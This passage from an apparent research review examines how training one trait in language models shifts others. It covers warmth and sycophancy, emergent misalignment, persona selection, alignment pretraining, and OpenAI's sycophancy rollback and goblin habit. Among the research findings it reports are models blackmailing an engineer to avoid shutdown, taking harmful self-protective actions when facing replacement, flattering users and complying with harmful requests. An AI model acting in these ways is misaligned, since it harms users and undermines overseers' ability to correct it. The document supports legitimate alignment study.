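All of these results concern a single trait across topics, such as unsafe advice about medicine and about DIY, so the line can't predict how training on unsafe advice affects a different trait like sycophancy. The line isn't evidence of a shared mechanism either, because the runs differ mainly in training strength, and stronger training alone can make two behaviors rise together. The effect of layer depth may also have nothing to do with personas, since Mukherjee and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-14B to answer questions about Wikipedia passages and tested it on other kinds of text and in other languages.

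### Two different traits

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, measured how changing one trait in a model affects others, using three models and 24 traits, including sycophancy, narcissism and cooperation. They raised each trait in up to four ways: an instruction, examples in the prompt, fine-tuning on 50 examples, and reinforcement learning. The other traits moved about a quarter as far as the target trait (median ratio 0.27).

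Fine-tuning for cooperation also made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests. Many side effects were stronger in one direction than the other. For example, fine-tuning for honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59 standard deviations, but fine-tuning for narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08.

The side effects of fine-tuning in one model resembled those of the same fine-tuning in the other models (a rank correlation of 0.71) more than those of reinforcement learning (0.42). The training method therefore mattered more than it should if these couplings were fixed features of the models. Since all the models trained on the same examples, some of the side effects probably came from other traits in those examples, which Hunter and colleagues acknowledge never show one trait alone.

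Much of the change didn't depend on which trait the fine-tuning targeted. The average effect of fine-tuning on all the other traits predicted what fine-tuning on one trait would do to another, with a rank correlation of 0.58 between the predicted and actual results. Fine-tuning on neutral examples also moved the traits, though less.

These results give only indirect evidence about warmth. Across all runs, sycophancy tended to move with narcissism and power-seeking, while agreeableness moved with caring about the user. That counts somewhat against a close link between warmth and sycophancy. However, fine-tuning for agreeableness failed to raise agreeableness in two of the three models, so there was no clean test of that link.

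### Training models to be warm

In the best-known experiment on warmth, Ibrahim and colleagues took 1,617 real ChatGPT conversations and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 answers in a warmer style without changing the content. They then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-Small, Qwen-2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o on the warm answers. When a user asks whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models answer that this is a hoax. In an example the researchers give, a warm model might instead call coughing "an interesting response".

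The warm models made more errors on all four sets of questions. The share of wrong answers rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average rise was 7.4 points, though the abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points.

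To measure sycophancy, the researchers added a wrong belief to each question, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', compared with 6.8 points higher on questions with no stated belief or emotion. Only about 4 of the 11 points came from the user's stated belief, so sycophancy can't explain all of the lost accuracy.

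Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the answers rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't have to harm accuracy. But training a model to be direct might itself improve accuracy and hide some general damage from fine-tuning.

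Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added the missing control by training models on the original answers as well as the warm rewrites. They used 15,870 conversations from the same source and three models with about 8 billion parameters. Llama's accuracy on common falsehoods fell by 9 points with either set of answers. The DeepSeek model's accuracy on math problems fell by 27 points with the original answers and 23 with the warm ones. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause is the mismatch between casual conversations and the test questions, and that warmth is not the root cause.

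Both results can be right. The cold control used only the larger models and about a tenth as many conversations, while Shi and colleagues trained small models on much more data. The small Llama was also the only warm model in the earlier experiment to lose general knowledge. So in small models, some of the damage that looks like it comes from warmth probably comes from fine-tuning itself.

The challenge is much weaker for sycophancy. In Shi and colleagues' test, the models already gave the sycophantic answer about 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so warm training could hardly raise it. Another of their results suggests that warm training can make models less honest. When the training data matched the test tasks, training on uniformly warm answers lowered a measure of honesty under pressure in all three models, by 9 to 23 points. Training on answers with a tone suited to each task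 lowered it less in two models and raised it in the third. However, those answers were also firm with users who were wrong, so the difference may not come from tone alone.

### A shared mechanism, a pattern in the examples, or warmth causing agreement?

The warm examples may have taught the models to agree. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), an earlier version of the same work, includes the instructions for rewriting the answers. The rewrites had to keep the facts unchanged, but also validate the user's feelings and sound like a trusted friend. The resulting training data would contain a lot of warm validation and perhaps very little warm disagreement.

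Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, tested a similar idea with a different side effect, compliance with harmful requests. Ordinary warm training made two of their four models more likely to comply. They then rewrote the same conversations so that the users were disagreeable and the assistant stayed warm while calming things down. Training on these made all four models warmer and less likely to comply than they were before any fine-tuning. This suggests that the compliance came from a pattern in the examples and wasn't a necessary result of warmth. The finding may not apply directly to sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that their warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals.

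The training examples can't be the whole explanation, because warmth can affect accuracy without fine-tuning. When Ibrahim and colleagues put the warmth instructions in the prompts of unmodified models, accuracy on questions that included a wrong belief fell by up to 14 points in Qwen and 12 in Llama-70B. The effect was weaker and less consistent than after fine-tuning. Some link between warmth and error must already have existed in these models, unless the instruction to validate feelings acted as a request to agree.

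Steering provides more direct evidence of a shared mechanism. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) examines how Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 represents emotions internally. According to *The geometry of yes*, an article about sycophancy in language models, the study linked the directions for "loving", "happy" and "calm" to sycophancy, and suppressing them made the model less sycophantic but harsher. The Transmitter's *What can AI teach us about emotions* describes the sycophancy as agreement with inaccurate statements. A shared mechanism would produce this pattern, but steering toward "loving" could also make the model's tone warmer first, and the warm tone could then lead it to agree.

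If warmth causes agreement but agreement doesn't cause warmth, making a model less sycophantic should not change its warmth. In *FIGS* (2026), a prompt to prioritize accuracy reduced sycophancy in all eight recent models tested, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, but seven of them more often failed to acknowledge users' feelings when they should have. Agreement may also cause warmth, or models may treat a request for accuracy as a request to be cold, although a prompt that explicitly allowed warmth still had this effect in two of four models. Holding the first sentence of each answer fixed would be a cleaner test of whether the tone causes the agreement, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not try it.

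The link also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that models playing more agreeable characters were more sycophantic in 9 of 13 cases, while GPT-OSS 20B showed the opposite pattern. Together, the results suggest that many models already associate warmth with agreement before any warmth training, and that warm examples strengthen the association unless they also include disagreement. The results don't show whether a single component produces both traits or a warm tone leads to agreement.

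### Is the slope like a correlated response?

The breeder's formula for a correlated response also implies a fixed slope. Selection on trait X changes X itself by i × h_X² × σ_X. Dividing the correlated response in trait Y by this change, with each in its own trait's standard deviations, gives

slope from X to Y = r_g × h_Y / h_X

The selection intensity i cancels out, so stronger selection moves both traits further but keeps the ratio between their changes the same. In the earlier example of plant height and seed weight, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.8, or about 0.31. Training a model harder has a similar effect in the work by Mukherjee and colleagues, and the probit also measures changes in standard deviations. Their β can therefore fairly be compared with the breeder's slope, as long as the training data, the two topics and the trainable layers stay the same.

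The analogy is weaker for two different traits. In the breeder's formula, the slope from Y to X is r_g × h_X / h_Y, so the slopes in the two directions multiply to r_g². They can differ in size, but if one is zero, the other must be zero too. The nearly one-way effect between humility and narcissism doesn't fit this well, although Hunter and colleagues ran each experiment only once. A likely reason is that a breeder selects on either trait within the same population, while a developer uses a different set of examples for each trait, each with its own side effects.

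It isn't known whether accuracy falls in proportion to the gain in warmth as a model is trained to be warmer. Ibrahim and colleagues measured errors only before training and after two passes through the data. They also saved copies of the four open-weight models after half a pass, one pass and one and a half passes, and measuring errors in those copies would answer the question.

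## Where do a model's ready-made characters come from?

Fine-tuning on bad advice seems to strengthen a bad character that the model could already portray, but this doesn't explain how the model learned to portray it. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop an idea they credit to many earlier writers: pretraining teaches a model to portray many characters, and post-training selects one of them, the assistant, and refines it. If they are right, some of the assistant's traits are correlated because they appeared together in people's writing.

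### Predicting text means predicting people

To predict how a story continues, a model has to keep track of what each character wants. Marks and colleagues gave the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the opening of a story in which Linda asks her ex-colleague David to recommend her for a job, not knowing he wants it too. In the model's continuation, David writes Linda a lukewarm reference. To write this, the model needs some representation of David's ambition and of how ambitious people behave. It needs the same skill to predict political speeches, forum arguments and stories about robots.

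According to the persona selection model, each dialogue that the model sees in post-training is evidence about what sort of character the assistant is.

Some odd behavior fits this account. Claude sometimes refers to "our ancestors" when explaining human biology. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model filled in the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in writing about AI takeover. It's hard to see how post-training could have rewarded that. In another experiment, researchers trained a model on descriptions of Pangolin, an assistant that answers in German. When they told the model to be Pangolin, it answered in German, although its training data contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

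Evidence also comes from inside the models. Sparse autoencoders trained on a base model usually still work on the post-trained version, so most features seem to keep their meaning. In one comparison, under 1% of features were specific to the post-trained model.

### How one trait brings another along

A calculation with invented numbers shows how selecting a character could link two traits. Suppose the model treats the assistant as either a careful adviser or a villain, and initially gives the villain a probability of 1 in 1,000. In its training text, careful advisers gave reckless advice 1% of the time and made hostile remarks 1% of the time. Villains gave reckless advice 50% of the time and made hostile remarks 40% of the time. Within each type of character, the two behaviors were independent.

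If training now shows the assistant giving n reckless answers, Bayes' rule gives

odds(villain after n answers) = odds(villain at the start) × (0.50 / 0.01)^n

so each reckless answer multiplies the odds by 50.

| Reckless answers in training | Probability of villain | Expected rate of hostile remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 71% | 29% |
| 3 | 99% | 40% |

The model makes hostile remarks more often even though the training examples contain none, because the characters who gave reckless advice in the original text were mostly the ones who made hostile remarks. Two traits that merely co-occurred in human writing now have a shared mechanism inside the model, because both depend on one variable, the assistant's character.

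The calculation also fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o stayed mostly aligned when the insecure code was for a security course. A careful programmer might well write such code on request, so writing it hardly changes the odds. Researchers now use this effect in a technique called inoculation prompting, which adds an explicit request for insecure code to the training prompts.

Real fine-tuning uses thousands of examples, and gradient descent doesn't apply Bayes' rule exactly. Marks and colleagues think the strictest version of this view, in which fine-tuning only updates beliefs about the character, is probably too strong.

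### Is the character the whole story?

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behavior its character explains. On what they call the operating system view, the network is a neutral simulator and any goals belong to the characters it simulates. The opposite extreme is the shoggoth view, named after a fictional monster, in which the network has alien goals of its own and only plays the assistant. Between these extremes, post-training might add a simple router that picks whichever character earns the most reward.

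The router matters for coupled traits, as one of their examples shows. Suppose a model can portray Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train it to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to portray an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. The trained answers would be the same, but a lying Alice might lie about other things too, while switching to Bob need not make the model less honest.

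One experiment counts against the purest form of the operating system view. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a probability problem (heads) and a plan to poison a city's water (tails). The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 such messages, the base model typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The assistant's preferences therefore affected text that the user was supposedly writing.

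The account is also rather hard to refute. Claude Haiku 4.5 once confirmed in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 and then told the user that this was incorrect, which few human characters would do. Marks and colleagues suggest that this was a failed attempt at portraying a consistent character. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit almost any strange behavior. They also acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to interpret than new ones. If so, researchers examining a model's internals will mostly find features that support the account.

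Other critics worry more about future models. *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts that developers can select a helpful character fairly easily, but calls persona theory an incomplete model of how AI behaves now and will behave later. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *the persona selection model* asks what will happen as reinforcement learning comes to use more computing power than pretraining. Marks and colleagues share this concern, since networks can learn Go from scratch by reinforcement learning, without human characters to draw on. Their impression is that the account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

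### Persona directions appear early

If post-training selects an existing character, researchers should be able to find its traits in the model beforehand. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf et al., 2026) looked for them in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B by extracting persona vectors for evil, sycophancy, rudeness and humor. Base models don't reliably follow an instruction to be evil, so the researchers described a character named Alex who intends to cause harm and let the model continue from a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbor's wallet.

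The first usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. Before that, the model's writing was too incoherent for the method to work, so the directions may have existed earlier. Traits developed at different speeds. The evil vector reached its full effect after about 12 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), while the humor vector had barely emerged by the end of pretraining. Vectors from early checkpoints also steered the finished chat model, and results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus-8B.

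Post-training did reduce some of these traits. Evil and sycophancy fell mainly during preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Moskvoretskii and colleagues conclude that post-training adjusts how strongly a persona shows rather than building it from scratch.

However, the earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones. That is far more than random directions would have, but only about 9% of an early vector's squared length lies along the final direction. The early vectors may work through this small overlap, or the finished model may have several directions that produce the same trait. Each vector also comes from a contrast in one trait, so finding it early doesn't show that a whole character with several traits existed by then.

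### From misalignment features back to the web

Vetter and colleagues tried to find out what kind of text the features behind emergent misalignment come from. In Gemma 3 27B, one of these features responds to prompts that ask the assistant to become "uncensored" or "evil". Using this feature, they had reached 62% misalignment, compared with at most 35% from fine-tuning the same model on bad advice.

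To check that the choice of feature mattered, the researchers steered each of three other models with 50 features chosen at random from the 200 that bad fine-tuning had strengthened most. For each feature, they recorded the highest misalignment rate it produced while the model stayed coherent. Depending on the model, this rate averaged 0.06% to 0.20% for the random features and 2.2% to 4.6% for features chosen by their meaning. The averages for the features chosen by meaning are low because only about a fifth of them had a clear effect, so a sinister description is a poor guide to what a feature does.

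Vetter and colleagues then ran a million web documents through the models and ranked them by how strongly they activated each of 23 features that could cause misalignment. The top documents included fan pages about villains, stories of domination and coercion, and sarcastic opinion posts. The models' developers don't publish their training data, so these documents came from an open collection that probably resembles it.

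If the bad character comes from such writing, training on it might bring the character out. For three of the features, Vetter and colleagues selected 1,000 documents and paired each with a request it could plausibly answer. In one version, the assistant's answer was the human-written document with web clutter removed. In the other, GPT-4o-mini wrote a new question and answer inspired by the document.

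The human-written answers produced at most 4.6% misalignment, and at that point about a third of the model's output was incoherent. The synthetic answers produced up to 10.4% with less than 10% incoherent. They also produced misalignment when the documents came from a different model's feature. Synthetic answers based on random documents produced 4.0% with the same model and training settings that gave 10.4%, so the villainous content accounts for more than half of the effect, but the way GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers accounts for some of it.

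In the human-written version, the assistant itself produced the villainous text, which weakens the explanation that a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is one. Perhaps training on an assistant that answers with a blog post teaches the model to write blog posts but gives it little evidence about the assistant's character. Many of the models trained on unedited documents did start to produce text that looked like web pages. Still, the form of the answers seems to matter more than we would expect from the persona account, as it did when Li, Dai and colleagues reformatted bad advice.

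The experiment is compatible with the idea that models learn bad characters from web text, because fine-tuning a finished chat model on 1,000 documents is very different from pretraining one on billions. Fine-tuning on a feature's top documents made the feature more active in 21 of 23 cases, so the text and the feature are connected, but it is unknown whether the text created the feature. Testing that would require pretraining a model on text with the villains removed.

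### Changing what models read about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did something similar with writing about AI. They pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens, followed by 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For two more models, they added synthetic documents to the ordinary text, making up about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

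The researchers then asked each model what an AI assistant would do in thousands of scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned option. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios in the first column of results but not those in the second.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, covered scenarios | Misaligned choices, new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 22% |
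| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Most of the difference remained after post-training. With a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model.

This is good evidence that text about AI affects how a model predicts an AI will behave. It is weaker evidence about character, because a model could do well on two-option questions by learning that AI systems in such dilemmas pick the nicer option. Tice and colleagues also trained only one model per condition.

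Another result is hard to explain with the simplest persona account. After post-training, the model trained on extra documents about badly behaved AI was less misaligned than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a clear representation of bad behavior may make it easier to train a model away from it. But adding such documents only near the end of base training left the finished model more misaligned. The amount of text about a character is therefore a poor predictor of how much the assistant will resemble it.

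Training models on text about good AI did not protect them against emergent misalignment. The villain calculation may explain why. If each reckless answer multiplies the odds of the villain by 50, dividing the starting odds by 10 delays the shift to the villain by less than one answer. A better starting character may help most when later training provides little evidence about character either way.

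OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* followed up this work. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) summarize OpenAI's findings as largely negative: the effects tended to disappear when the models learned to reason, and more realistic tests showed no clear improvement.

### Writing a new character from the start

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, gave the model a specific character to learn. They inserted short comments into about 10% of the pretraining documents, half of them harmful and half benign by volume. In each comment, an assistant reflects in the first person on the document so far and its relation to a written set of values, or constitution. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. One model was trained with the comments throughout pretraining,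 another with the same comments only in the final stage, and a third without them.

On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the comments, the model trained on the comments throughout chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the model trained without them. Adding the comments only at the end of training gave no improvement. In smaller models trained on a fifth as much text, early comments made little difference to these choices, so the benefit may grow with scale, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Late comments worked at least as well as early ones at making the model resist attempts to get around its rules.

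The improvement on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training answers were written in the same character's voice. Minder and colleagues call this persona binding, because post-training has to attach the assistant to the character from pretraining. Vetter and colleagues propose a similar explanation for their synthetic answers, that fine-tuning attaches an existing character to the assistant.

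In one test relevant to coupling, they removed every post-training example that cited a particular article of the constitution, then gave the model prompts where that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the model still cited the missing article at 21% of its usual rate. Training on some of the character's habits had therefore brought back others that the model had seen only in pretraining, though the link was fairly weak.

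### Stories and explanations

Midtraining is a stage before post-training in which developers can train a base model on additional documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution and on fictional stories in which an AI behaves admirably. Together, the documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a test scenario where an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down.

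The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the improvement probably came from something more general than learning what to do in a blackmail scenario. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse in a related test when the AI had a name other than Claude, as one would expect if safety training had attached good behavior to a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the stories need special content or whether any stories about kind AI would work.

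Their results also show how much post-training can do without new documents. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on a group of such tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations reduced the rate only to 15%. Training it on a much smaller set of conversations, in which the assistant gave users thoughtful advice about their own ethical dilemmas, brought the rate close to zero. Kutasov and colleagues think the reasons given in the answers made the difference. This fits the persona account, because an AI with good values and one that is afraid of being caught might both refuse to blackmail someone, but they would give different reasons.

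Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) show most clearly that documents can determine which traits go together. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, they trained two copies of Llama-3.1-8B on documents explaining a set of cheese preferences, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. One copy's documents attributed these preferences to valuing affordable things, and the other's to valuing American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically, on the cheese preferences alone. The first copy began to prefer affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

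The fine-tuning data was the same for both copies, so it can't explain the difference. In the genetic comparison, selecting for the same trait changed a different second trait in each copy, depending on what the copy had been trained on before. Hahm and colleagues created a comparable link using documents about invented characters.

Li and colleagues also used the method on safety. They trained models on documents explaining why an AI shouldn't protect itself in ways that harm others, then fine-tuned them on ordinary conversations. In scenarios where the AI faced replacement, the rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Without the documents, fine-tuning on conversations that included the assistant's reasoning lowered the rates to 48% and 14%. With enough of these conversations, Qwen3-32B did about as well as it had with the documents.

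### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues tested how durable such effects are, using an invented world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. They trained one model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another on text about dispatchers who maximize profit. They then trained both on 8,192 examples in which the two motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, the first model followed the charter 90% of the time and the second chose profit 92% of the time, much as the cheese experiment would suggest.

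The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, replaced by ones that favored the opposite motive. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose profit 46% of the time. In conversation, the first model still endorsed the charter about as often as before. So the documents had a much more lasting effect on how the model described itself than on what it did.

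Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model that learns some of a character's rules also learns the rest. The charter documents described seven rules, and fine-tuning demonstrated five of them. The models learned those five almost perfectly. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, compared with 19% without the documents, and Gemma-3-27B followed them 37% of the time, compared with 26%. These gains shrank when the documents still described the two rules but no longer showed dispatchers applying them. Presenting the seven rules as one character's code linked them, but not strongly enough for a developer to train five and rely on the model to follow the other two.

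## What can be learned from traits that arrive in the same product update?

Baines and colleagues knew exactly which 164 training examples they had replaced. But a chatbot update changes many things at once, so even the company that made it may have to work out afterwards why the model behaves differently. OpenAI has published accounts of two such cases: an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, and a series of models that kept mentioning goblins.

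### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

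The update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others, and each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought the ratings had probably increased the sycophancy, since users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

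*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, is more definite about the cause. It reports that teams at OpenAI examined the parts of the update and found that the cause was too much weight on exchanges that users had liked. That may be correct, but neither account describes an experiment that tested the parts separately.

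OpenAI's checks before launch did not include a test for sycophancy. The update did well on the existing tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. Any one of the changes could therefore have looked "beneficial" in its separate tests even if it increased sycophancy.

### What the rollback can't show

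A rollback undoes every change in an update at once. If the flattery then subsides, something in the update caused it, but that could be any one change or any combination of them. In this case even the timing is unclear, because OpenAI had changed the system prompt the night before the rollback.

The programmer Simon Willison compared leaked copies of that prompt from before and after the Sunday change. The old prompt told the model to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to avoid sycophantic flattery. Willison (2025) first blamed the old wording for the sycophancy, then added a correction saying that OpenAI had said this line wasn't the cause and that other people had reported it had been there for much longer. The new instruction was a temporary remedy, and an instruction that suppresses a trait doesn't reveal where the trait came from.

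The earlier version was also sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, known internally as GG, although its chief executive had complained that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding by going back further. The April changes can't explain sycophancy that was already there in March. GG also illustrates co-occurrence. There is no obvious reason why skill at math should make a chatbot flatter people, but both came in the same checkpoint, so OpenAI couldn't roll back the flattery and keep the math skill.

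To find out which change in the April update contributed to sycophancy, OpenAI would have to train several versions of the model from the same starting checkpoint and measure sycophancy in each under the same system prompt.

| Training run | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Old recipe | How much sycophancy existed without the update |
| All the changes | Whether the problem recurs |
| All the changes except the ratings signal | Whether the ratings were necessary |
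| All the changes except those for memory | Whether memory was necessary |
| All the changes except fresher data | Whether the new data was necessary |
| Old recipe plus the ratings signal | Whether the ratings are enough alone |
| All the changes, with the primary reward back at its old influence | Whether weakening that reward was the cause |

The last run, which keeps the ratings signal but restores the primary reward to its old strength, tests OpenAI's own explanation most directly. If sycophancy returned to its old level, the weakened primary reward would be the likely cause. If it stayed high, the ratings or another part of the update must be able to produce it without that weakening. OpenAI can answer part of the memory question without training, by switching the feature on and off for the same model.

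### How changes can pass alone and fail together

OpenAI's explanation is at least arithmetically plausible. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the standard result for the ideal outcome of such training:

π*(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) exp(r(x, y) / β)

Here π₀ is the probability of answer y to prompt x before training, π* is the probability afterwards, r is the reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. Training therefore multiplies the odds of a flattering answer over a candid one to the same prompt by exp(gap/β), where the gap is the flattering answer's reward minus the candid one's.

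In an example with invented numbers, the model starts out equally likely to give a flattering or a candid answer, and β is 0.25. Under the old rewards, flattery scores 1 point below candor. Each of three changes moves the gap 0.4 points in flattery's favor, either by rewarding flattery or by weakening the signal that penalizes it.

| Changes included | Reward gap | Flattering answers |
|---|---|---|
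| None | −1.0 | 1.8% |
| Any one | −0.6 | 8.3% |
| Any two | −0.2 | 31% |
| All three | +0.2 | 69% |

If the company accepts up to 10% flattery, each of the three changes passes on its own, but the combined update fails badly. Adding the three increases would predict only 21% flattery. Adding them in log-odds, where each change contributes 1.6, would have predicted the failure.

### Sycophancy and approval

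In this case, the link between sycophancy and user approval is easy to confuse with the link between sycophancy and whatever else was in the update.

Sycophancy is linked to approval because some users like answers that agree with them. A reward based on their ratings passes this preference on to the model. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about post-training, suspects that OpenAI trained a reward model to predict thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he suggests that this reward was too easy to over-optimize, so the model kept raising its score in ways that no longer improved its answers. If so, the reward caused the sycophancy directly, and any developer who trains on similar ratings should expect the same problem, whatever else is in the release.

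User approval can also affect a model's traits without being a training reward. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that engineers made many versions of the April update and tested a handful of the best on users. The standout was HH, which users preferred and returned to more often. Choosing a version by its popularity, like choosing parents in breeding, also favors traits correlated with popularity. Suppose there were five candidates, with a correlation of 0.5 between approval and sycophancy. The most popular would on average be 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in approval, and so about 0.58 above the mean in sycophancy. This selection could still happen if the ratings signal were removed from training.

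Sycophancy and fresher data, by contrast, may be linked only because they arrived in the same release. Comparisons with later models need the same caution. GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, was less validating than GPT-4o, and some users complained that it was colder. The two models differed in too many other ways for this to show that warmth and sycophancy go together. The experiment in which Ibrahim and colleagues trained models to be warm is much better evidence.

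### Where the goblins came from

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality, which had a system prompt that asked for playful language. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of the goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

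OpenAI then compared answers the model had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with "goblin" or "gremlin" and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to be higher for the answers with creatures. Because the tasks were the same, the difference can't come from goblins turning up in tasks where scores were high anyway. But answers with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways, and that playfulness may have raised their scores. OpenAI could separate the two effects by replacing each creature with something duller and scoring the answers again.

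A small part of a reward can be enough to transmit a trait. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on models trained with scores from a judge model. The part of the reward that differed between judges made up only a few percent of the reward's variance. Removing just this part stopped the trait from passing to the trained model in both settings tested, while the rest of the reward still taught the model the required format.

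The Nerdy reward applied only to answers written under the Nerdy prompt. Yet as creature words became more common under that prompt during training, they rose by nearly the same factor without it. For example, mentions might rise from 1% to 10% with the prompt and from 0.01% to 0.1% without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit probably transferred from one setting to the other. This is reasonable, although only a training run without the Nerdy reward could rule out another cause acting in both settings.

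The habit could also spread through the training data. Developers reuse some of a model's answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, so once a reward has made goblins more common in those answers, the next round of fine-tuning trains the model to mention them even more. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and its fine-tuning data contained many goblins and gremlins. OpenAI also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tic words, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. The company never launched GPT-5.5 with the Nerdy personality, but the model still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 had.

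### Did the habit spread through the model or through the data?

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, tried a controlled version in small models, fine-tuning them on answers that mention goblins. When every example came with the opening line of the Nerdy prompt, goblin mentions occurred mostly under that prompt, at a rate 61.9 percentage points higher than the average under other prompts. The result changed when the model had already been trained on goblin answers without any system prompt. The table gives the share of answers that mention goblins.

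| Goblin training | Under the specific prompt | Under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 40.2% | 46.4% |
| Specific prompt | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| No system prompt, then specific prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

Training a model to mention goblins under a specific prompt produced almost no mentions elsewhere when that was its only goblin training, but it added about 22 points elsewhere when the model already mentioned goblins in ordinary conversation. This fits the loop that OpenAI describes. Reused answers could first have made goblins part of ordinary conversation, and rewarding them under the Nerdy prompt would then have increased them everywhere.

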